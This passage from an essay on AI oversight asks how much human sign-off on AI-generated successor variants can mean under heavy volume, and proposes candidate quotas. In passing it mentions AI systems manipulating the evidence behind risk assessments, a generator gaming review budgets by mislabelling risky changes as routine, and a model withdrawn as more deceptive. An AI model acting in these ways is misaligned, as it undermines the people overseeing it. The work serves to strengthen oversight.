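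If the laboratory deployed all 300 variants, it would have to decide 300 times a week whether a modification was substantial. It is much more likely to deploy a few and keep the rest for internal use, where the duty to publish a report for each new or substantially modified model does not apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. At 300 variants a week, the laboratory would make about 3,900 between quarterly summaries. Officials could spot a worrying trend in a summary, but it would arrive too late to help anyone decide whether a particular variant should become a parent.

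The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices seek authorisation for future changes in advance, by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

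Such a plan could in principle cover all 300 variants a week, because the regulator reviews the range of changes once. The manufacturer would still have to use the agreed method to test each version it introduced, so the plan reduces the number of applications much more than the amount of testing. The plan also needs a limit on total change from the approved device, or a long series of permitted updates could add up to something the regulator never considered.

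CERRE gives an example of how updating one AI system within an approved plan can still cause a problem in another. In an imaginary hospital, one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system retrains it within its approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen among AI agents that pass work to each other, so a plan for one agent should include tests with the others.

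Advance approval suits a device with one narrow purpose, whose manufacturer can say how accurate every future version must be. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A laboratory could more safely approve a change in advance, such as a faster way of running the same model, when a computer can confirm that the outputs stay identical. New training data offers no such guarantee, so a plan that allows it would still have to require testing each successor before promotion.

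## What a sign-off means when the reviewer could not look closely

When a successor needs a fresh review, a person usually signs an approval at the end. Engineers and customers then rely on that approval when they build on the successor or use it, and if something goes wrong, an investigator asks the signer to explain why. The record may look the same whether the signer spent two weeks or two minutes on the review.

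### What the signature claims

A sign-off makes four claims about the person who gives it:

- They knew enough to judge the candidate.
- They had enough time to do so.
- They could have refused.
- They accept responsibility for the decision.

The first three claims make the fourth one fair. Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally excused people who acted under force or in unavoidable ignorance, and a signer gives up both excuses in advance. If any of the first three claims is false, an employer can still punish the signer, but the signature is much weaker evidence about the candidate.

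A reviewer who examines ten variants of the same agent learns what usually goes wrong and may judge the tenth better than the first. Volume becomes a problem when candidates come from many lineages and the reviewer has to rely on descriptions they haven't checked, often written by the generator. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on an industry panel about generative AI and describe staff who use it to produce reports on subjects they don't know, then send them for a "sanity check" to an expert, who may be the first person in the process to understand the subject.

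Time is the easiest condition to lose. Tate and Yang say that a 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to check. They also say that authors once did about 80 per cent of the work and reviewers 20 per cent, and that those shares have now reversed. These figures are impressions from one panel, not measurements.

A sign-off is weaker evidence that a candidate is sound when the reviewer had too little time to look closely. Suppose that 2 per cent of candidates have a serious flaw. A thorough review catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones, a glance catches 10 per cent, and neither rejects a sound candidate. An approved candidate then has a 0.4 per cent chance of being flawed after a thorough review and a 1.8 per cent chance after a glance, which is only slightly below the original 2 per cent.

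A reviewer can have the formal power to reject candidates but not the time to use it often. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a 20-minute explanation, a reviewer with 2.4 minutes per candidate loses the time for eight others with each rejection. Some of the reviewers Tate and Yang heard about just "let it go". Tate and Yang also warn that overloaded experts may resign, and that less senior colleagues who trust AI output and sign quickly may replace them. The reviewers least willing to sign without reading would then leave first.

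The fourth condition is that the reviewer accepts blame for their approvals and can answer for them. Someone can accept blame for any number of approvals, since that takes only a signature, but being able to answer for them is much harder. A person who approves five successors a month can probably explain each decision a year later, while someone who approves 200 a day can only point to the record.

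### How well people check a machine's recommendation

Reviewers under pressure often lean on an automated reviewer or a test result. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Much of the best evidence of this comes from medicine, where researchers know the right answer and can plant errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a course on using AI, and each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical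 adjustment. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, and their training had warned them that AI makes mistakes.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent.

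Reviewers seem more likely to accept wrong AI suggestions when disagreeing takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions, which is direct evidence that a reviewer's freedom to refuse depends on how much work refusing takes. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

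Two older studies measured the effects of volume and rarity. Ancker and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary-care clinicians and found that they became 30 per cent less likely to act on a software reminder with each additional one in a visit. Patients who trigger many reminders may also be more complicated to treat, which could explain part of the fall. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. If the same happens in review, reviewers will miss a larger share of the flawed candidates when a generator makes fewer of them.

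None of these people were approving AI successors. The medical results may understate the problem, because a doctor with six cases has far more time for each than an overloaded code reviewer. They may also overstate it, because an engineer can rerun a program, which a radiologist can't do with a scan. The closest evidence from software comes from the company where silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled as output grew, but that study could not show how carefully anyone had read.

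### Three approvals

Suppose a reviewer has 200 approvals due by the end of an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 48 minutes, the batch needs 160 hours, or 20 working days. If 2 per cent of the candidates are flawed, the batch contains four flawed ones on average. Thorough reviews would let 0.8 of them through on average, while glances would let through 3.6.

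The reviewer may know the system well but lack the time to review every candidate, and they can refuse to sign only if their manager will accept a late batch. The most honest option is to review ten candidates properly, sign those, and mark the other 190 as unreviewed, so that a signature still means a proper review and everyone else knows which candidates nobody has checked.

Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post by a user of a European Commission forum, gives the example of a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. The post calls this "human-as-shield", because the signature assigns legal liability but reflects no judgement. It gives no source for the thousand, but at that rate an eight-hour shift would allow about 29 seconds per reading. The post also points to lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading law firm, who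 filed documents with invented citations. It goes too far in concluding from this that no human review can catch AI errors, since a lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up. The firm's failure to do so is a reason to ask how much time its reviewers had.

Suppose a manager approves a process instead of each item, signing once to let any variant go into use if it passes certain tests and changes only certain files. This sign-off can meet all four conditions, since the manager may have had weeks to study the process and could have turned it down. But it is a claim about how often the process lets flawed variants through. If 300 variants a week go into use and 1 per cent of them have a serious flaw, the manager should expect about 156 seriously flawed variants a year. The signature means little if the manager never asked for an estimate or had no good reason to accept that figure,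 and nobody should count it as human review of each variant.

In the third case, a committee of five approves a batch after reading a one-page AI summary. If each member examined the candidates independently and missed 20 per cent of serious flaws, only about one serious flaw in 3,000 would get past all five. But if the summary they all read omits 10 per cent of the serious flaws, all five will miss those flaws however carefully they read, so the extra signatures add almost no protection against an omission.

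The summary may also rest on manipulated evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, anticipates a time when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that analysts then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. A committee can't judge this from the summary alone, so at least one member needs access to the original records and time to read some of them.

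### When nobody could have known

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes the rules it follows as it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control. His examples include programs that evolve by mutation and selection, where the programmer never writes the final code. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

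His argument applies well to a successor that an expert could not judge even with a month to do it. It applies less well to the reviewer with 200 approvals, who could have understood any one of the candidates in 48 minutes. That reviewer's ignorance comes from a schedule that somebody chose.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson rejected blaming either whoever sits at the top or the whole organisation. He argued that individuals are responsible to the extent that their acts or omissions contributed to the result, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone whose job was to find out. The claim that someone else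 would have done the same is also a poor excuse.

On this view, relying on the summary doesn't excuse the committee members, and the engineers who built the summariser share responsibility for the decision even though the committee made it. How much blame each deserves depends on what they could have checked.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which early accounts blamed the operators. A control-room light had indicated only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. A reviewer who sees a "passed" label is in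 much the same position, since the label shows only that a test accepted the candidate.

These arguments are compatible. There may be cases where nobody deserves full blame, several people deserve some, and the organisation puts all the blame on the person whose name is on the form.

### Does responsibility move to whoever set the pace?

A natural reply to Matthias is that overload leaves no gap, because responsibility moves to the person who decided how many candidates to generate and how many reviewers to hire. Suppose a director assigns those 200 candidates a day to one reviewer. The director can't predict which candidate will be flawed, but they can multiply 200 by 48 minutes per review and see that most will go through unread. They also have time to think and could choose a different number. The director therefore meets the conditions for responsibility much better than the reviewer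 does.

The reply holds up fairly well when we ask what caused the harm. Suppose a thorough review catches everything that a glance catches, and more. Then of every 100 serious flaws, 90 get past a glance, and a thorough review would have stopped 70 of those. The schedule therefore accounts for about 78 per cent of the flaws that escaped. The other 22 per cent would have escaped a thorough review too, so the director's staffing decision did not cause them to escape. If nobody could have judged a candidate in any amount of time, staffing did not cause the harm, though someone still chose to promote a system that nobody could judge.

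Responsibility for a rushed review is harder to assign when no single person set the pace. One team may decide how many variants to generate, another may set the release date, and the finance department may limit hiring. Each decision can look reasonable on its own, so the problem of many hands returns at a higher level. A company can reduce this problem by making one person responsible for keeping the three decisions consistent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes close to this role, overseeing how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, including whether that work gets enough resources.

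The person who set the pace may also blame competitors. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument about whether to slow down, but a much weaker excuse for a misleading sign-off, because a company in a hurry can still record that it promoted a variant without review.

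The reviewer keeps some responsibility too. Someone who signs 200 approvals without mentioning that they only glanced at them has misled the people who rely on those signatures, even if the workload was somebody else's fault. How much we should blame the reviewer depends mainly on whether they could have disclosed this without risking their job.

### What developers and laws ask someone to sign

Four sets of rules show how far current practice meets these conditions. Anthropic's policy, now in version 3.4, requires regular risk reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial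 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires independent audits, though the details given here come from an engrossed version of the bill, which may differ from the final law.

| Rules | Who answers for what | Variants never released | Ratio of review to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report | Only those that could pose significantly more risk than models in earlier reports | None |
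| OpenAI's proposal | The senior leader of a training run answers for its safety case | Covered through the run that produces them | None, but a run pauses if people don't respond to alerts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People with authority to intervene oversee each high-risk system | Mostly not covered | None, except two people for certain biometric matches |
| Illinois law | A lead auditor signs a yearly report on compliance | Covered through the company's own rules on internal use | None |

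Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. The reports must cover at least any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An agent that runs its own search for successors would probably qualify, but most of the variants it tries would not. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group if it can justify the grouping. This is sensible for 300 nearly identical variants, but the two people who approve the report then depend on someone else's judgement that the variants are alike.

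The policy's change log records a rare case of a developer giving reviewers more time. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, though a large increase in computing power could require one sooner. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

However, refusal may have become harder to justify. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version commits the company to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, although the company says it would consider pausing in others. An executive who wants to refuse can no longer always point to a fixed rule and may have to argue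 that the risks outweigh the benefits. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

OpenAI's older rules focused on release. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches Critical, the highest risk level. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally deployed models only "in some cases".

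*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its September proposal, OpenAI wants such arguments for training as well, which would move the decision to an earlier stage. It calls them an aspiration because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

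卜 describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

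On paper, this set of rules best meets the conditions for a meaningful sign-off. The dissenting report gives the signers information that the training team might have overlooked, and the individual vetoes make refusal possible. Of the four sets, only this one automatically pauses production when people fall behind. But a tired employee can acknowledge an alert without investigating it, and one safety case may cover a run that produces any number of variants.

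OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to release. But a variant that stays in research and helps produce the next one may never reach either review.

OpenAI has shown that it can reject a whole model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes reporting that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, arguing that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the problem goes deeper than specific rules. Neither the cancellation nor Robinson's criticism shows how often a less senior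 reviewer can reject an internal variant and have that decision stand.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Support could include enough time, but the Act doesn't set an amount. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time for their checks either.

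The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act mostly exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into use. A laboratory's unreleased variants would therefore usually fall outside Article 14, unless the laboratory used one for a high-risk purpose such as screening its own job applicants.

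Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, with annual audits from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the engrossed bill, the computing power used to define a "frontier model" includes both original training and later fine-tuning, so a large model with a small modification still qualifies. This avoids the difficulty with the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. Large developers must also describe how they review risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company.

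The lead auditor's signature certifies the results of the audit, which covers the company's conduct over a year. A laboratory that made 300 variants a week would make about 15,600 a year, and the auditor would not have to examine any particular one. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. If a company's standards let one person approve 200 variants a day, an auditor could find that the company had fully complied.

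The bill does give auditors a way to raise the problem. Their report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for those controls. An auditor could reasonably ask how many approvals each of those people signed, how long they had for each, and how often they refused.

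## Limits on how many candidates may be submitted

A candidate quota would limit how many candidates a generator may submit in a given time, so that whoever signs has enough time to review each one. None of the four sets of rules in the previous section ties the number of candidates to the hours available for review. Factories and computer networks have long limited incoming work in similar ways, but the term "candidate quota" does not seem to have an established meaning in AI development.

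### Working out the number

If each review takes h hours, Q candidates a week take Q × h hours. Suppose a manager wants reviews to fill at most a share u of the H hours that reviewers have each week. Then Q × h can be no more than u × H, and dividing by h gives the largest quota the team can handle:

quota = target utilisation × reviewer hours ÷ hours per review

Three reviewers at 40 hours a week provide 120 hours in total. If the target is to use 80 per cent of those hours for review and a proper review takes 6 hours, the quota is 0.8 × 120 ÷ 6 = 16 candidates a week.

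The team keeps the other 24 hours free for reviews that run long, because a team with no spare time can never clear a backlog. A quota also lets the developer space submissions out. If we treat the team as one fast reviewer, a verdict takes 1.25 working days on average when the 16 candidates arrive at random times and about 0.7 days when they arrive at even intervals.

The 6 hours must include all the time people spend on a candidate. If a quarter of candidates get a second review that takes 2 hours, the average rises to 6.5 hours and the quota falls to 14.

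Suppose the generator makes 2,000 candidates a week and an automated filter passes only 16 of them to reviewers. If 40 of the 2,000 have a serious flaw that doesn't affect their ranking, a flawed candidate reaches the reviewers about once every three weeks. But if the flaw raises scores enough, all 16 could be flawed, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of flaws would still approve about three flawed candidates each week.

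Safety therefore depends heavily on the filter. The quota gives people time to review candidates properly, but the filter determines which candidates they review. The filter needs its own thorough review and sign-off, and the generator must not be able to change it.

### Limiting generation, submission or promotion

A developer could let a system generate 2,000 variants a week, submit 16 and promote three. Each of these numbers limits something different.

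A limit on generation saves computing power and gives the search fewer chances to find a variant that exploits the evaluator. It is the only one of the three that restricts what can go wrong while developers are still training and testing variants. But it also loses the most discoveries, and in a search for something like a cap set it would achieve nothing.

A cap on submissions protects reviewers' time but does not limit the search, so in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, unreviewed variants can still become parents of new ones.

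A cap on promotion limits how many successors go into use or produce the next variants. Suppose 0.4 per cent of approved candidates have a serious flaw, as in the earlier example of thorough review. Promoting 16 a week would put about 3.3 flawed successors into use each year, compared with about 0.6 if three a week were promoted. But with only a promotion cap, the generator could still send reviewers 2,000 candidates to choose from.

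The formula calculates the submission cap. For systems that build on their own output, developers would also need to require review before any variant becomes a parent, at least after the lineage has moved a set distance from the last approved version.

### Five designs

The table applies five kinds of limit to the same team, then shows what happens if candidates become more complicated and each review takes 9 hours instead of 6.

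| Design | Rule for this team | If a review takes 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 16 candidates a week | The work exceeds 120 hours, and the backlog grows by about 2.7 a week |
| Limit on work in progress | At most 8 candidates waiting or under review | Submissions slow to about 13 a week, and the backlog can't exceed 8 |
| Cap that tightens with the backlog | 16 a week, minus a quarter of any backlog above 4 | The backlog levels off at about 15 |
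| Quota weighted by risk | 96 hours of review a week, with more hours for riskier changes | About 10 candidates a week, once someone corrects the estimate |
| Quota per lineage | 2 a week from each of 8 lineages | The same as the fixed cap |

A fixed cap is easy to explain and check, but someone has to recalculate it whenever the work or the team changes. If one of the three reviewers goes on holiday, the correct quota falls from 16 to 10.

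A limit on work in progress adjusts itself, because a new candidate can enter only when another leaves. GitHub introduced this kind of limit for public projects in June 2026. According to GitHub's *limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), maintainers (the people who run a project and review its changes) can set how many pull requests an outside contributor may have open at once. A contributor who reaches the limit has to close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* adds that pull requests opened by a person's AI agents count towards that person's limit. Otherwise, people could get around the limit by running more agents.

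A safety weakness of this design is that the limit doesn't stop reviews from becoming shallower, since places open up faster when reviewers skim. When another candidate is always waiting, the design also leaves reviewers none of the spare time that the formula allows for. A developer would have to set a minimum depth of review separately.

A cap that tightens as the backlog grows can reduce submissions gradually instead of stopping them all at once. Under the rule in the table, a backlog of 24 reduces the next week's quota to 11, and a backlog of 68 reduces it to zero. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on AI and software development, describes two ways to keep an overloaded system working. Backpressure slows the source, while load shedding discards some of the work. A tightening quota provides backpressure only if the generator makes fewer candidates in response. Otherwise, the surplus builds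 up before submission and goes out of date. The essay cites OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests, and says that in such projects many changes become too old to merge.

Weighting candidates by risk replaces the limit on their number with a budget of review hours. Suppose a change to a safeguard takes 24 hours to review, a new tool takes 6 and a routine edit takes 2. A team with 96 hours could then review two safeguard changes, six new tools and six routine edits. But someone has to classify the candidates correctly first. Letting the generator classify its own changes creates an incentive to label risky changes as routine, since routine changes use less of the budget.

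The open-source project curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, introduced a sorting rule of this kind in October 2026. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, explains that it now handles reports of low and medium severity in public and keeps only high and critical ones private. Reviewers could quickly tell that over 90 per cent of recent reports were below high severity. The rule lets more people share the work, though each report takes as much effort as before. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, which Stenberg accepts as unavoidable. He isn't worried that reporters will understate a flaw, because they almost never do. That experience doesn't apply to a generator competing for review hours, which would gain from making a change sound minor, whereas bug reporters gain from making a flaw sound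 serious.

Quotas per lineage stop one prolific line of successors from taking every place. They also need an overall cap, because a thousand lineages with two places each could still submit 2,000 candidates. If every branch counts as a new lineage, a system can gain places by branching, so it is safer to count all descendants of one approved ancestor together.

Candidates with two parents are harder to count under a lineage quota. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) studies a similar problem at AI conferences that limit papers per author. A student's only paper may be rejected because a professor who co-wrote it exceeded the limit with other papers, and the study proves that no rejection rule can always avoid punishing authors for their co-authors' excess submissions. Similarly, the quota could exclude the only candidate from a promising small lineage because it borrowed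 code from a large one.

### Choosing which candidates get a place

The obvious way to rank candidates is to divide the estimated value of each one, if it passed, by the hours its review would take. A candidate with an expected gain of 6 points and a 2-hour review goes ahead of one with a gain of 10 points and a 6-hour review. This makes good use of reviewers' time if the estimates are sound, but it keeps selecting candidates that resemble past successes.

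Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching when every test is expensive, also gives credit for uncertainty. A common version tests whichever option has the highest

predicted score + β × uncertainty,

where β sets how strongly the search favours options that few results bear on. Suppose one candidate has a predicted score of 80 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 76 with an uncertainty of 6. With β at 0.5, the first candidate wins by 81 to 79. With β at 2, the second wins by 88 to 84.

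Kang and Yoganarasimhan adapted this idea to text in TextBO, a system that improves the prompts used to generate advertisements and other outputs. An LLM critic reads the scores so far and summarises what has worked. The system then produces several edited versions of the current prompt, generates an advertisement from each, and keeps the version that the critic predicts will do best. After repeating this step several times, the system runs one real test of the result, so the critic's predictions replace most of the expensive tests.

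They prove that, under certain conditions, picking the best of N edits approximates the rule above, with β growing in proportion to √ln N. Going from 10 edits to 10,000 would only double β, so generating many more drafts adds little exploration. In eight advertising scenarios, TextBO improved faster per evaluation and reached higher final scores than two strong alternatives. The experiment shows that a search can use fewer evaluations, but because the evaluations came from LLMs imitating consumers, it doesn't test how well the method would allocate human review.

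Favouring uncertain candidates is reasonable when choosing what to review, because a person will examine the candidate before anyone uses it. Using the same rule to choose what to promote would be dangerous, since it would put the least understood successors into use.

Diversity is another reason to pass over a high-scoring candidate. The top 16 of 2,000 may be near copies of one variant, all with the same flaw. A developer could group similar candidates and admit no more than two from any group. Reviewers would then have more chances to see a flaw they recognise, and rejecting one group would still leave other candidates on the week's list.

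Some places should go to candidates drawn at random from those the filter discarded, because otherwise nobody will know whether it is discarding valuable ones. Suppose two of the 16 places each week are random. If reviewers find no valuable candidate among the 104 drawn in a year, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 2.8 per cent of the discards are valuable. The filter discards nearly 2,000 candidates a week, so it could still be losing up to about 56 valuable ones weekly. The random places use an eighth of the quota and reveal only large filtering errors, but a faulty scoring rule like the reversed one in Ganesan's sorting-network search could easily cause errors that large.

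### Open-source projects that restrict contributions

Software projects have the most experience with such limits. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. ("AI slop" means poor AI output that someone submits without much checking.)

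WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, allows each outside contributor three open pull requests. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust, according to *The Final Bottleneck*. The game engine Godot bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-generated code, according to Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026). *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects such as tldraw and Flue that refuse all outside pull requests and have their own agents write changes instead. Because the maintainers control these agents, they can slow generation when they fall behind.

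Bans on AI-generated contributions are still unusual among large projects. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, cites a site that tracks the policies of 221 prominent projects, 24 of which have such a ban. Most of the rest accept AI-assisted work with conditions such as disclosure or human review.

Disclosure of AI use is a poor basis for filtering submissions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 13.9 per cent of the pull requests maintainers identified as slop disclosed the use of AI, and another 1.6 per cent did so after a maintainer asked. Two-thirds were linked to an issue (a recorded problem or request), so a rule requiring such a link would have let most of them through. People did most of the filtering. Maintainers flagged 97.5 per cent of these pull requests and closed 90 per cent,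 while bots closed 5.9 per cent. The study covers only slop that somebody noticed, so it can't show how much went undetected.

There is little measured evidence of what the caps achieve. GitHub quotes an AutoGPT maintainer who says the limit made the team want to review pull requests again, and a Homebrew maintainer who says it keeps outside contributions to a level the project can cope with. GitHub chose to publish these testimonials about its own product, and gives no figures on waiting times or faults. It also acknowledges that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of others. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation can now apply a limit to all its projects from one place, but someone can still spread submissions across many organisations.

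Experience at curl suggests that a project with a good automated filter may still need a cap on submissions. Chiang reports that Stenberg wrote in January that pull requests were not a problem because nobody looked at one until it had passed all 200 automated test jobs. By October, AI-assisted pull requests were rising steeply and some were poor, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project cut its limit to two open pull requests per contributor, whether or not they use AI.

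### What happened when curl stopped paying for bug reports

A bug bounty pays people who report security flaws. Curl's ran from April 2019 to the end of January 2026, when Stenberg ended it to remove the incentive to make up reports. According to Chiang, it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. In earlier years, over 15 per cent of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did.

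The junk reports then stopped. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent, while reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate. For every 100 reports the project received in 2025, fewer than five of them real, it now received about 200, around 30 of them real. Each real one needs a fix and a public notice, so better submissions created more work. AI tools also improved over the same months, so we can't tell how much of the change came from ending the payments.

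Stenberg (2026) then announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July and delay its next release by two weeks to make room for a surge in August. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to neglected work, and only one report arrived by private email.

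The July stop gave people a rest but didn't reduce the work for long. Three weeks after reopening, the expected surge had not come and few reports were arriving, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2026*. But just before the September release, the maintainers had to pause their assessments again, and Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* describes a long queue afterwards. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026* reports 24 pending vulnerabilities, a record for one release cycle. Later that month, the project received about ten new reports a day.

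A quota should work better for AI variants than for bug reports, because refusing a variant usually does less harm. A flaw in curl is still there when nobody reads the report, and attackers can find it with the same AI tools. An unreviewed successor does no harm while its parent remains in use and nothing is built on the successor. The exception is a successor that repairs a safety fault in the parent, so developers should reserve some of the quota for repairs.

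### Conferences that limit papers

Scientific conferences also have more submissions than their reviewers can read carefully. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulates two kinds of limit: caps on papers per author and rules that favour authors with a past acceptance. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has a rule of the second kind for 2027, which lets authors who are new to major venues submit only one paper that lacks a co-author qualified to review for the conference in return.

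In the simulation, the ICLR rule reduced submissions by only 3.6 per cent and cut the reviewing time per paper written from 6.0 hours to 5.8. A much stricter cap, under which each lead author submits only the two papers they rate highest, didn't reduce the reviewing load much either. Neither limit made much difference to the very best papers. The conference still accepted the same number of papers, so when a limit kept out a good paper, its place went to whichever paper the same noisy reviews ranked next.

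A cap per author affects only authors who would otherwise exceed it, so it does little when thousands of people submit a paper or two each. But in a laboratory, a few generators each produce thousands of variants, so a cap on each generator would remove most of the submissions.

The benefit of the stricter cap depends on authors judging their own work well. The simulation assumes that an author's rating has random error of size 1, compared with 2.45 for a full review. That assumption is not safe for a generator, because the experiments described earlier found that models judge research proposals too optimistically. A laboratory that lets a generator choose its own best 16 would need evidence that the generator chooses well.

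These simulations and the open-source cases concern reviewers' workload and the quality of submissions. No published study seems to have tested whether a candidate quota makes AI models safer. The argument for a quota therefore rests on calculations of review time and on the evidence that overloaded people check less carefully.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both imposed much coarser limits in 2026. Security incidents prompted them, not review backlogs.

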